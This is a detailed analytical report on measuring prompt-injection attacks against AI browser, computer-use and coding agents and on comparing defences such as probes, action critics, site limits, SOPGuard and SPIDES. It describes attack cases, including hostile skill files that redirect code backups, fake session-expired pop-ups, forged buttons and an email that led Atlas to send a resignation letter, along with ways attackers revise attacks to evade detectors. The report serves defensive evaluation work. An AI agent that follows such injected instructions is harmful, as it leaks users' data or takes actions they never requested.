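After 200 attempts, success would be practically certain. The measured rates are probably lower because some scenarios are much harder than others. The two later percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, and Anthropic's more recent computer-use tests have 14 scenarios. If the February test had the same number, the attacker failed all 200 attempts in three scenarios even without safeguards, and probably succeeded quickly in some of the others.

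Two attack rates are therefore comparable only if they are measured over the same number of attempts. In the July results from Gray Swan's benchmark, fifteen attempts produced at least one success 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, a tenfold difference. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, so comparing that rate with Opus 5's fifteen-attempt rate would make the two models look similar.

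### What an average hides

In the July computer-use test, 0.54% of the 2,800 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, or about 15. All of these were in one of the 14 scenarios, so the attacker's success rate there was 15 in 200, or 7.5%. All 2,600 attempts in the other 13 scenarios failed, so the 0.54% average doesn't match the rate in any single scenario.

The difference matters more as the number of attempts grows. The table below assumes that each attempt in the weak scenario had an independent 7.5% chance of success and that attempts in the other scenarios had none.

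| Attempts per scenario | Chance of a success, calculated from the 0.54% average | Actual chance in a randomly chosen scenario | Chance in the weak scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 7.5% |
| 10 | 5% | 4% | 54% |
| 200 | 66% | 7% | Nearly 100% |

Someone who put the average into the formula would expect about two-thirds of the scenarios to fall after 200 attempts, when only one in 14 did. But a user whose work resembled the weak scenario would be in far more danger than the average suggests. This happens whenever scenarios differ. If pᵢ is the success rate in scenario i and p̄ is the average of these rates, then

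average of [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ] ≤ 1 − (1 − p̄)ⁿ

The two sides are equal for a single attempt or when all scenarios are equally easy to attack.

Averaging can also make a test look larger than it is. The 2,800 attempts cover only 14 scenarios, though they give a fairly good estimate of how Opus 5 behaves in those. Even if Anthropic had drawn the 14 at random from everything users do, finding one weak scenario among them would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 34% for the true share of weak situations. Another 2,800 attempts on the same scenarios would barely narrow that range.

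### When the tested system changes

Opus 5's figures changed between the July and September reports even without the stronger attacker:

| Test of Opus 5 without injection filters | July | September |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, with thinking | 0.56% | 2.68% |
| Coding, without thinking | 0.41% | 3.61% |
| Computer use, with thinking | 0.54% | 0.18% |
| Computer use, without thinking | 0.39% | 3.57% |
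| Browser use, with thinking | 3.70% | 2.09% |
| Gray Swan's benchmark, within 15 attempts | 2.0% | 4.8% |

One cause was a settings error. Anthropic explains in its September report that some runs labelled "without thinking" had let the model think. The software developers use to access the newest models had started turning thinking on by default, and Gray Swan's tests had not explicitly turned it off. The error affected the Claude 5 models in coding and computer use.

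In July, Opus 5 seemed to resist computer-use attacks about equally well with and without thinking. In the corrected September figures, the attack rate is about 20 times higher without thinking. A developer who relied on the July figures and turned thinking off to save money might have made an agent much easier to attack.

Another cause was the change of model partway through a test. The September tests were the first to include these substitutions, and Opus 4.8 gave 57% of the answers in Opus 5's coding test with the older attacker. A rough calculation suggests that this could explain the whole rise from 0.56% to 2.68%. If Opus 4.8 had kept its July rate of 7.03% on its share of the requests and Opus 5 had kept its own rate on the rest, the combined rate would have been

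0.57 × 7.03% + 0.43 × 0.56% ≈ 4.2%

This is more than Anthropic measured. The calculation is approximate because the filters send Opus 4.8 particular kinds of requests rather than a random sample.

The tests changed too. The browser test shrank from 129 scenarios to 110, while Gray Swan's benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks. The results therefore don't establish that Opus 5 became safer in the browser or more vulnerable on the benchmark. Comparisons between models within one report are more reliable, although they can still mix different models' answers.

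### An audit of published rates

Many of the highest published rates come from older models. In an audit published in June 2026, Saban tested whether similar attacks still work on newer ones. Saban built eight websites, including an imitation bank, shop and staff portal, and wrote 56 attacks by hand. Some used hidden text or pop-ups, and others changed form labels. A program then checked whether the agent had done something that only the attack called for, such as typing a particular code.

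The benchmark contains 793 runs, which Saban calls episodes, but only a fifth of them tested the newer models:

| Runs | Models | Type of task | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 564 | Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o | One step | 6.5% |
| 71 | Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o | Several steps | One, against GPT-4o |
| 158 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | Several steps | Two, both in a task that Saban later excluded |

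Nearly all the successes in one-step tasks came from notices that the task was already complete and the agent should stop. These attacks waste the user's time but don't steal anything. The single success against GPT-4o in a longer task is also weak evidence, because GPT-4o couldn't complete any of those tasks even without an attack.

Saban's main result, no successes in 140 runs on the newer models, puts a 95% upper limit of 2.6% on the true rate. It leaves out a task in which the agent had to report a bank balance. The balance on the page no longer matched the one in the checking program, so the program couldn't tell whether the agent had completed the user's task. But in two of those runs, the agents did stop when a false notice told them to. Including the task gives two successes in 158 runs, or 1.3%, which is arguably the fairer figure. (Four of the 140 runs and six of the 158 contained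 no attack, which hardly affects either result.)

The newer models' resistance didn't seem to depend on careful instructions. In some runs, Saban told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to follow any notices it saw on the page, and the model still ignored the attacks. Saban concludes that the resistance comes from the model's training. This part of the study had only 24 runs across four sets of instructions.

Saban also tried an automated attacker in 100 more runs. It never succeeded, but this is weak evidence about attackers like Shade. It had only five attempts at each combination of task and attack, compared with Shade's 200 per scenario. It added random strings to handwritten attacks, and its only feedback was whether the attack had succeeded. Since the search stopped at the first success, it could never build on a partial success.

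#### The comparison with coding

The same two models did much worse as coding agents when they loaded hostile skill files written by Saban. The strongest attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6 hid a harmful script in a long checklist of ordinary programming steps and succeeded in all 40 runs. Saban reports an average success rate of 33.3% across three attacks, or 40 successes in 120 runs, so the other two attacks never worked.

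One of those two failures was the strongest attack on GPT-5.4. The attacker told the agent to add a "backup" location for the user's code, one the attacker controlled, and succeeded in 79 of 100 runs. The average success rate against GPT-5.4 across six attacks was 66.8%. A user can't tell from either model's average how that model would respond to a particular attack.

Saban attributes the gap between browsing and coding to training, since developers have had many public browser attacks to train against but few hostile skill files. This is plausible, but the two tests also differed in other ways. The browser attacks imitated published ones, while the coding attacks were a selection from the 54 methods in Saban's collection. The tasks were different too, and a program judged success in the browser, while a language model judged it in coding.

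#### Which results others can reproduce

Saban then examined six published studies. Four appeared earlier in this report: TRAP, RedTeamCUA, MUZZLE, and Zhang and colleagues' pop-up study. The other two are RL-Hammer, which trains a language model to write injections, and WASP, a test of web agents.

| Study | Published attack success rate | Saban's result with similar attacks on newer models | Can others reproduce the original rate, according to Saban? |
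|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 98% for GPT-4o, 26% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 of 40 | Only by using its attack program |
| WASP | 58.3% begun, 0–17% completed | 0 of 40 | No |
| TRAP | 25% on average for six models | 0 of 40 | Partly |
| RedTeamCUA | 42.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not tested | No |
| MUZZLE | No single rate given | 0 of 2 | Partly |
| Pop-ups | 86% | 1 of 30 | Partly |

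Saban did not strictly reproduce any of the six original rates. For RL-Hammer, WASP, TRAP and MUZZLE, Saban wrote new attacks from the papers' descriptions and tried them on different models. The results for RL-Hammer, WASP and TRAP come from the same 40 runs, which covered ten attacks, so each attack was tried only a few times. The pop-up result comes from VPI-Bench's pages, not from Zhang and colleagues' original test.

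Saban says four of the six studies combine a retired model with attack texts the researchers never released, which would make their rates permanently impossible to reproduce. Saban's table clearly supports this only for WASP. It lists the availability of TRAP's and MUZZLE's models as mixed, and Saban writes in the paper's limitations that RedTeamCUA's models were still available. Xiong and colleagues also had some success using RedTeamCUA's original wording against Claude Opus 4.6, so it can be useful on newer models too.

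Researchers can't repeat a test from a description of the attack alone when the exact wording matters, and companies keep retiring the tested models. Saban recommends that researchers publish either the attack texts or the program that generates them, but criminals could use either one too.

Saban thinks the high published rates come mainly from machine-optimized wording. RL-Hammer's training lets its texts drift far from natural language, so they may not resemble anything a model has learned to reject. The jump in Opus 5's rate under the stronger version of Shade fits this idea. But Saban changed the wording and the models at the same time, so the audit can't separate their effects. The pop-ups reached 86% without such optimization, so better models more likely explain the fall in their success rate.

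### Errors in both directions

Laboratory tests often give attackers advantages they wouldn't have on the web. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they're attacking, and that repeated attempts make them easier to detect. Researchers also often make sure that the agent encounters an attack, whereas most pages on the live web contain none. A 2% success rate in such a test therefore doesn't mean that attacks will succeed in 2% of a user's tasks.

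Anthropic's argument is stronger for a company's private system than for a product that anyone can buy and attack in private. An attacker who practices on their own copy could realistically make 200 attempts, though they still won't know everything about a victim's settings or tasks.

Fixed tests have the opposite weakness, because they leave out whatever an attacker would invent next. For example, with Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, none of the browser attacks that professionals had developed against Opus 4.7 succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 110 scenarios. But nobody in the test could revise those attacks after seeing how Fable 5.1 or the safeguards responded.

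The Decoder also reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, under a heading that said the model "may have solved" browser-based prompt injection. The later coding result shows how much a better attacker can change the measured rate, though it doesn't refute the browser result, because it concerns a different surface and weaker safeguards. Even if a test is perfectly representative, zero successes in n independent scenarios would rule out, at 95% confidence, only attack rates above about 3/n, which is 2.3% for 129 scenarios.

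The choice of attacks can also favour one model over another. Models targeted in Gray Swan's competitions tend to do worse on the benchmark that Gray Swan built from those attacks, because participants tailored the attacks to those models. Anthropic now leaves such models out of its comparison. The comparison may still put Anthropic's own models at a disadvantage, because Gray Swan tests them without special protection against injections, while other companies' models run on their public services, which may include such protection.

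These errors don't reliably cancel out. For Opus 5 in coding, the older version of Shade gives an attack rate of 2.68% and the stronger version gives 90.93%, and there is no principled way to tell where between them a real attacker's success rate would fall. A high rate at least proves that attacks are possible under the test's conditions. How strongly a low rate suggests safety depends on how good the test's attackers were, since it proves only that they usually failed.

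### What a usable figure must state

A reader who wants to use an attack success rate needs to know:

- the date, the exact model and its settings, and whether another model could answer in its place
- which safeguards were on
- the surface, the number of scenarios, and whether the agent was certain to meet the attack
- whether the attacks were fixed or the attacker could revise them, which model the attacker had practised on, and what feedback the attacker received
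- the number of attempts per scenario
- whether success meant that the agent tried to obey, finished the harmful action, or also hid it from the user, and who or what judged this
- the number of successes and attempts in each scenario, as well as the average
- how often the agent completed ordinary tasks, since an agent that can't do its job may only look resistant.

Opus 5's reported attack success rate of 0.54% is accurate but tells readers little without the test conditions and the breakdown by scenario. In July 2026, an automated attacker made 200 attempts against Opus 5 in each of 14 computer-use scenarios it had already practised on, with extended thinking on and injection filters off. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one scenario, where the success rate was about 7.5%.

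## Which protections limit what an attacked agent can do, and at what cost?

Suppose a kettle review contains instructions for a shopping agent to open the user's email and copy the latest messages into a form. The agent's developer can train the model to ignore the instructions, run a filter that detects them before the model acts, or have a second program block the form submission. The developer can also keep the email account out of the agent's reach, or make the agent ask the user first. Training and filtering make the agent less likely to follow the instructions, while the other protections limit the harm if it does. All of them can interfere with ordinary work.

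### Training the model

Developers train a model on known attacks so that it learns to carry on with the user's task. OpenAI also trained an automated attacker to find new ones. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* describes a demonstration in which the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. Atlas was supposed to draft an out-of-office reply, but it followed the email's hidden instructions and sent the user's resignation to the CEO. OpenAI then trained Atlas against attacks like this one.

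The July browser test shows how much more resistant to attacks a model can become without external safeguards. With all safeguards off, attacks succeeded more than eight times as often against Claude Opus 4.8 as against Opus 5. Training also inconveniences users little, because it adds no extra checks or questions to a task.

Its weakness is that a model may not resist attacks that differ from those it was trained on. The clearest example is Opus 5's rate of 90.93% against the stronger version of Shade, although Opus 4.8 gave some of the answers behind that figure.

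Developers can also warn the model, which is easier but seems to do very little. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* tested three published warnings against pop-ups. Attacks on a browser agent succeeded in 89.3% of runs without a warning and in 89.4% to 93.7% with one. Showing a computer-use agent examples of how to refuse cut the attack success rate from 92.0% to 36.9%, but it rose to 69.8% once the attacker could revise the pop-ups.

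### Filtering what the agent reads

A filter inspects a page, email or other input and flags anything that looks like an attack. Anthropic calls its filters probes, and they check the results of each tool call before the model acts on them. In the September tests they helped much more in coding than in computer use:

| Model, with thinking | Coding, stronger attacker: probes off → on | Computer use: probes off → on |
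|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% → 12.80% | 0.07% → 0.07% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% → 34.09% | 2.50% → 1.93% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% → 18.21% | 0.18% → 0.18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% → 15.76% | 2.25% → 1.46% |

In coding, the probes cut the attacks' success rate by about four-fifths for Opus 5 but a fifth for Sonnet 5. Of the four models, Sonnet 5 was the safest without probes, but Fable 5.1 was the safest with them. A developer therefore can't choose the safest product by looking at the model alone.

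In computer use, only two attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 and five against Opus 5 in 2,800 attempts, so there was very little for the probes to stop. Without thinking, more attacks succeeded against Opus 5, but the probes lowered the attack success rate only from 3.57% to 3.29%, compared with a drop from 4.86% to 1.04% for Sonnet 5 without thinking.

#### False alarms

A filter can catch every attack by flagging every page, so its false alarms matter as much as its misses. Wang and colleagues tested five published detectors on pages that contained attacks and imitated X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms, and on clean pages from the real web. The ranges below cover the five kinds of site.

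| Detector | Attacks missed | Clean pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| WebSentinel | 0–1% | 6–44% |
| WARD | 0–2% | 26–47% |
| PromptArmor | 0–18% | 12–44% |
| BrowseSafe | 41–64% | 7–39% |
| DataSentinel | 27–100% | 0–85% |

The best result in the table was WebSentinel's on GitHub, where it missed no attacks and flagged 6% of clean pages. Even at that rate, an agent opening twenty clean pages would have a 71% chance of at least one false alarm, if the alarms were independent. If one page in 1,000 were hostile, the filter would raise about sixty false alarms for every attack it caught.

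#### Attackers who know the filter

The benchmark of visual attacks tested what happens when an attacker knows how a defence works. Its pop-ups look like ordinary notices, such as a message that the user's session has expired and they need to sign in again. The button leads to the attacker's page or starts a download, but its destination appears only in the page's code, so a filter that checks only the screenshot can't detect where the click will lead.

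The attacker had up to ten attempts per page, including the original, and could change the wording and appearance after each failure. Averaged over all the defences, the revised attacks succeeded in about 92% of runs for both a browser agent and a computer-use agent. With no defence, attacks succeeded in 89.3% of runs for the browser agent and 92.0% for the computer-use agent.

A detector called SnapGuard held the original attacks on the browser agent to a 15.9% success rate, but the revised attacks succeeded in 80.6% of runs. Nearly all its alarms had come from a measure of visual complexity, which flagged pages that scored below a threshold. Plain borders in the screenshots happened to push most attack pages below it, so SnapGuard was mostly reacting to the page's appearance, which the attacker could change.

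The researchers then retrained another detector, WARD, on their own attack pages. The retrained version stopped all the original attacks, but it also flagged 76.7% of harmless pop-ups shown to the browser agent and 38.9% of those shown to the computer-use agent, up from 1.1% of each before retraining. An agent with this filter would often stop at harmless pop-ups.

These rates come from a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and are weak evidence about the best commercial agents. The revised pop-ups also worked on two somewhat larger models without further changes, with average success rates of 83.9% to 94.7%.

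### Checking what the agent does

A check on actions tests whether the agent's next step fits what the user wanted, so it doesn't have to recognize hostile text. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) explains how Chrome does this with a separate Gemini model called the User Alignment Critic. The main model proposes an action, and the critic approves or rejects it. After a rejection, the main model can try another plan, and after repeated failures it can hand the task back to the user.

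The critic receives only a description of the proposed action and no unfiltered text from the page, so text in a kettle review can't reach it directly. The critic also has less information about the situation as a result. Whether it would catch the forged "Read More" button probably depends on whether the browser or the misled model writes the description. The browser would name the real button, "Buy Now", but the model would repeat its mistake. Parker gives no figures for how many attacks the critic stops.

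The benchmark of visual attacks does report figures for a similar check, DeAction, which compares each action with the user's task and the current screenshot. DeAction cut the success rate of the original pop-ups from 89.3% to 70.4% for the browser agent and from 92.0% to 60.9% for the computer-use agent. Revised pop-ups succeeded in 74.1% of runs with the browser agent and 88.3% with the computer-use agent. DeAction also flagged actions in 43 of 60 harmless runs with the browser agent, but in only 5 of 60 with the computer-use agent. Half of these harmless runs used a clean page, and the other half used a page with an ordinary cookie banner.

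### When two layers are better than one

Anthropic's auto mode combines the probes with a program that blocks dangerous actions. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded in Anthropic's browser tests without safeguards and with auto mode on.

| Model, with thinking | July, 129 scenarios | September, 110 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% → 0.08% | Not reported |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% → 0% | Not reported |
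| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% → 0% | 2.09% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% → 0% | 0.28% → 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Not reported | 6.04% → 0.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Not reported | 2.64% → 0% |

These are the best results for any protection Anthropic tested. Of 1,290 attempts against Opus 4.8, about 406 succeeded without safeguards and one succeeded with them. The only successful attempt against Fable 5 also came through Opus 4.8, which had taken over the session.

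Anthropic says the two layers fail independently because one examines what comes in and the other what goes out. This matters because the chance that an attack gets past both is

P(filter misses) × P(check misses | filter misses)

If two layers of protection each miss 5% of attacks, 0.25% get through when the misses are independent, but 5% get through when both layers miss the same attacks, so the second layer adds nothing.

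The filter and the check are more likely to fail independently because they examine different things, but they may still miss the same attack. For example, an attacker's notice about an expired session could pass the filter, and signing in again could pass the check. An attacker who searches for weaknesses will look for attacks that pass both.

The browser results show only the layers' combined effect, so they can't settle the question. The layers left one success where there had been about 406, or roughly 0.25%. Two independent layers that each missed 5% of attacks would produce that rate, but so could one excellent layer and one useless one. To tell these cases apart, Anthropic would have to report how many of the attacks the filter missed were stopped by the check.

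The testers developed the September attacks against Opus 4.7 and didn't adapt them to auto mode either, so the near-zero rates are much weaker evidence about an attacker who practises against auto mode. The tables also don't show how often auto mode blocked harmless actions, so it's unclear how much it hinders users.

### Limiting which sites and accounts the agent can reach

A limit on access can work even when the model is completely misled. The simplest limit is to give the agent no logins. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT Atlas had a "logged out mode" for this. An agent without logins can still compare products but can't answer the user's email.

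Google wants Chrome's agent to keep its logins but use them only on sites relevant to the task. Parker describes two lists of sites for each task. The agent may read sites on the first list, and may also click and type on sites on the second. A separate program decides whether a new site is relevant, without seeing the contents of any web page. Chrome is also designed to keep the agent from seeing frames that come from unlisted sites, and it restricts addresses written by the model to known public ones, much as ChatGPT does.

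The first version of this system tracked only the second list, which may be why Roesner and Kohlbrenner found in early 2026 that Gemini could still read a frame from another site. By August, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) listed the limit on sites as one of three main protections in Chrome. Berschadski adds that employers can apply their data rules to agents, so an agent can't export a file that its user isn't allowed to export.

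These lists can't protect the user from hostile text on a site that the task needs. The list has to include the kettle shop and its reviews, for example. If the lists are too short, the agent will get stuck whenever a task unexpectedly requires a site that isn't on them. Google says it is still adjusting the balance.

#### Data that crosses between sites

SOPBench, the test Wang and colleagues published in June 2026, measures how often agents carry private data from one site to another. The user first has the agent handle private data on one site, such as a bank or pharmacy. The agent then visits a second site containing hostile instructions to write that data into a post or form. A run counts as a violation only if the agent writes exactly the data the attacker asked for.

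Atlas did so in 99 of 150 runs, or 66%. The rate for BrowserOS, an open-source browser running GPT-5.4, depended heavily on the second site. Handwritten attacks succeeded in 3% to 42% of runs on imitation Reddit pages and in 81% to 100% on imitation Google Forms. Forms normally ask for information, so filling them in may have looked like part of the task. When a program rewrote the attacks to improve them, the rates on the Reddit pages rose to between 31% and 73%.

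BrowserOS could leak data even with no attacker involved. In one test, a page contained a frame from another site, and the user asked the agent to summarize the page and type the summary into a text box. The agent copied private data out of the frame every time. It never did this when it visited the two sites one after the other with no attack on either.

The same researchers built a protection called SOPGuard, which works as follows:

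1. When the agent reads something, SOPGuard labels it with the site it came from.
2. When the agent writes new text based on what it has read, such as a summary, the new text inherits the labels of its sources.
3. When the agent is about to type text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with that page's origin.
4. If they differ, it stops and asks the user.

With SOPGuard, the violation rate in BrowserOS fell to 0%, both with and without an attacker. Tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer, and the number the agent completed did not change significantly.

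The second step is the weak point because the model itself works out which sources went into a new text. GPT-5.4 and o3 were usually right, but GPT-5.4-mini made more mistakes. Attacks that tried to corrupt the labels succeeded only slightly more often than the original attacks, though the researchers expect stronger versions are possible.

SOPGuard also does not check actions within one site. A review could still lead the agent to order the wrong kettle from the same shop, or to post the customer's address in a public comment there.

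### Asking the user

SOPGuard's 0% means no data crossed between sites without the user's approval, so its protection depends on how the user responds. Other products also rely on users. Chrome's agent asks before visiting certain banking or medical sites and before signing in with a saved password. It also tries to stop before buying something or sending a message. Users can watch its progress in a log and take over at any point. Atlas had a "Watch Mode" for sensitive sites.

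Confirmation is most useful when the user can easily see what is wrong. Someone who asked for an out-of-office reply would almost certainly refuse to send a resignation letter. Confirmation is much less useful when the request is vague, as when Claude in Chrome asks to click on a website, or when the requested action resembles the task. In *Invisible Ink Threats*, simulated and real users without technical expertise approved about three-quarters of the agent's requests.

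Asking the user for approval more often doesn't solve this, because each request takes time and people may stop reading them. If the user has to approve every click, the agent saves them little work. The agent therefore has to ask only at the few steps that matter, and an attacker can try to influence its judgement of which steps those are.

### Planning without reading hostile text

Unlike the protections described so far, another approach keeps untrusted text away from the model that makes decisions. In the "dual LLM pattern", which Willison proposed in 2023, one model plans the actions without seeing untrusted text, and a second model, which can't act, reads it. The planner refers to the contents only by labels, such as "review 2". It could, for example, decide in advance to search for kettles, have the second model extract their prices and ratings, and add the best one under $40 to the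 basket. A review can affect which kettle is chosen, but it can't add a step such as opening the user's email.

CaMeL builds on this pattern by tracking where each piece of data came from. It can fail when the attacker's data fits a step already in the plan, as the fake cookie notice did. A fixed plan is also hard to write for a website the planner hasn't seen.

*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to browsers by letting the planner see the trusted parts of a page. The user lists trusted sites, and their operators label the contents. A shop would mark its prices as trusted, its reviews as untrusted, and the customer's saved card as readable only by the customer and the shop. The planner then sees the prices but gets placeholders instead of the reviews.

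The planner can have an isolated model process the hidden text, or it can reveal the text to itself. Once it has revealed a review, SPIDES assumes that the review may have influenced everything the planner does next. It then applies two main rules:

- On a trusted site, where the user may have an account, the agent can click, submit forms or open pages only if no untrusted text could have influenced the action.
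- Elsewhere, or when it types without submitting, the agent can send data if no untrusted text could have influenced the action or if the receiving site is allowed to see the data.

If an action breaks its rule, SPIDES asks the user. It always blocks tools that run code in the browser.

The researchers tested this on 28 artificial websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. In 50 of the attacks, they simulated the worst case by replacing the main model's response with the attacker's chosen actions whenever hostile text reached the model. In the other six, the attacker planted false data and the models responded normally. None of the attacks succeeded against SPIDES, whereas 53.2% to 73.2% succeeded against SOPGuard, depending on the model. SOPGuard did badly mainly because it doesn't control what happens within a site.

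The cost in usefulness was moderate, and two of the five models completed at least as many tasks with SPIDES as without it:

| Model | Tasks completed without protection | Tasks completed with SPIDES |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 82% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58% | 67% |

Opus 5.5 improved because SPIDES hid passwords and similar material that would otherwise have triggered the model provider's safety filters. SPIDES required an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. Model use cost an estimated $0.37 to $1.42 per task, up from $0.17 to $0.66 without protection.

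The 0% success rate follows from the design, but only if its assumptions hold. Website operators have to label their pages correctly, and the test assumed a user who approved every safe request and refused every unsafe one. Zverev and colleagues compare the labels to the accessibility information many sites already provide, but an operator who mislabels a review as trusted would remove the protection. SPIDES also works only with text summaries of pages, not screenshots, and it can't always distinguish between recipients on the same site. Since the isolated model can report to the user, a fake review could still lead to a bad recommendation.

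### Better models or a different design?

In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it's had to protect its Atlas AI browser*. OpenAI compared it to scams aimed at people, but was optimistic that finding attacks early, training against them and adding safeguards would reduce the risk and make attacks harder to carry out. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that experts see the risks as "a feature not a bug".

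Seven months later, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* was much more hopeful. The case for better models is that they have improved quickly and can judge situations that no fixed rule anticipates. Even the stronger version of Shade never succeeded when Fable 5.1 itself answered. Better models also protect users on today's websites, before operators label anything. If progress continues, strict limits could do users more harm than they prevent.

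One reason to change an agent's design is that a new attacker can succeed more often than the measured attack rate suggests. Parker calls Chrome's main model "inherently vulnerable" because it reads untrusted pages, even though Google trains it against known attacks. Zverev and colleagues want guarantees that hold whichever model is in use. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that reliability depends on the whole system. When an agent deletes the wrong file, the underlying error may have been giving it too many permissions.

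The evidence doesn't support relying on the model alone, and the companies don't do so in their own products. The zero attack success rate behind The Decoder's headline applies only with auto mode on. But a new design can't replace a good model either. SPIDES can stop a review from making the agent send the user's email to a stranger, but the model still has to judge which reviews to believe.

How much protection is worthwhile depends on the task. If an agent only compares kettles and has no logins, a well-trained model may be enough, since the worst likely result is a bad recommendation. If an agent can read a company's email and make payments, one successful attack could be very expensive, and an attacker can keep trying. In that case, it is reasonable to accept a few extra approvals and some failed tasks in exchange for a limit that still holds when the model has been misled.
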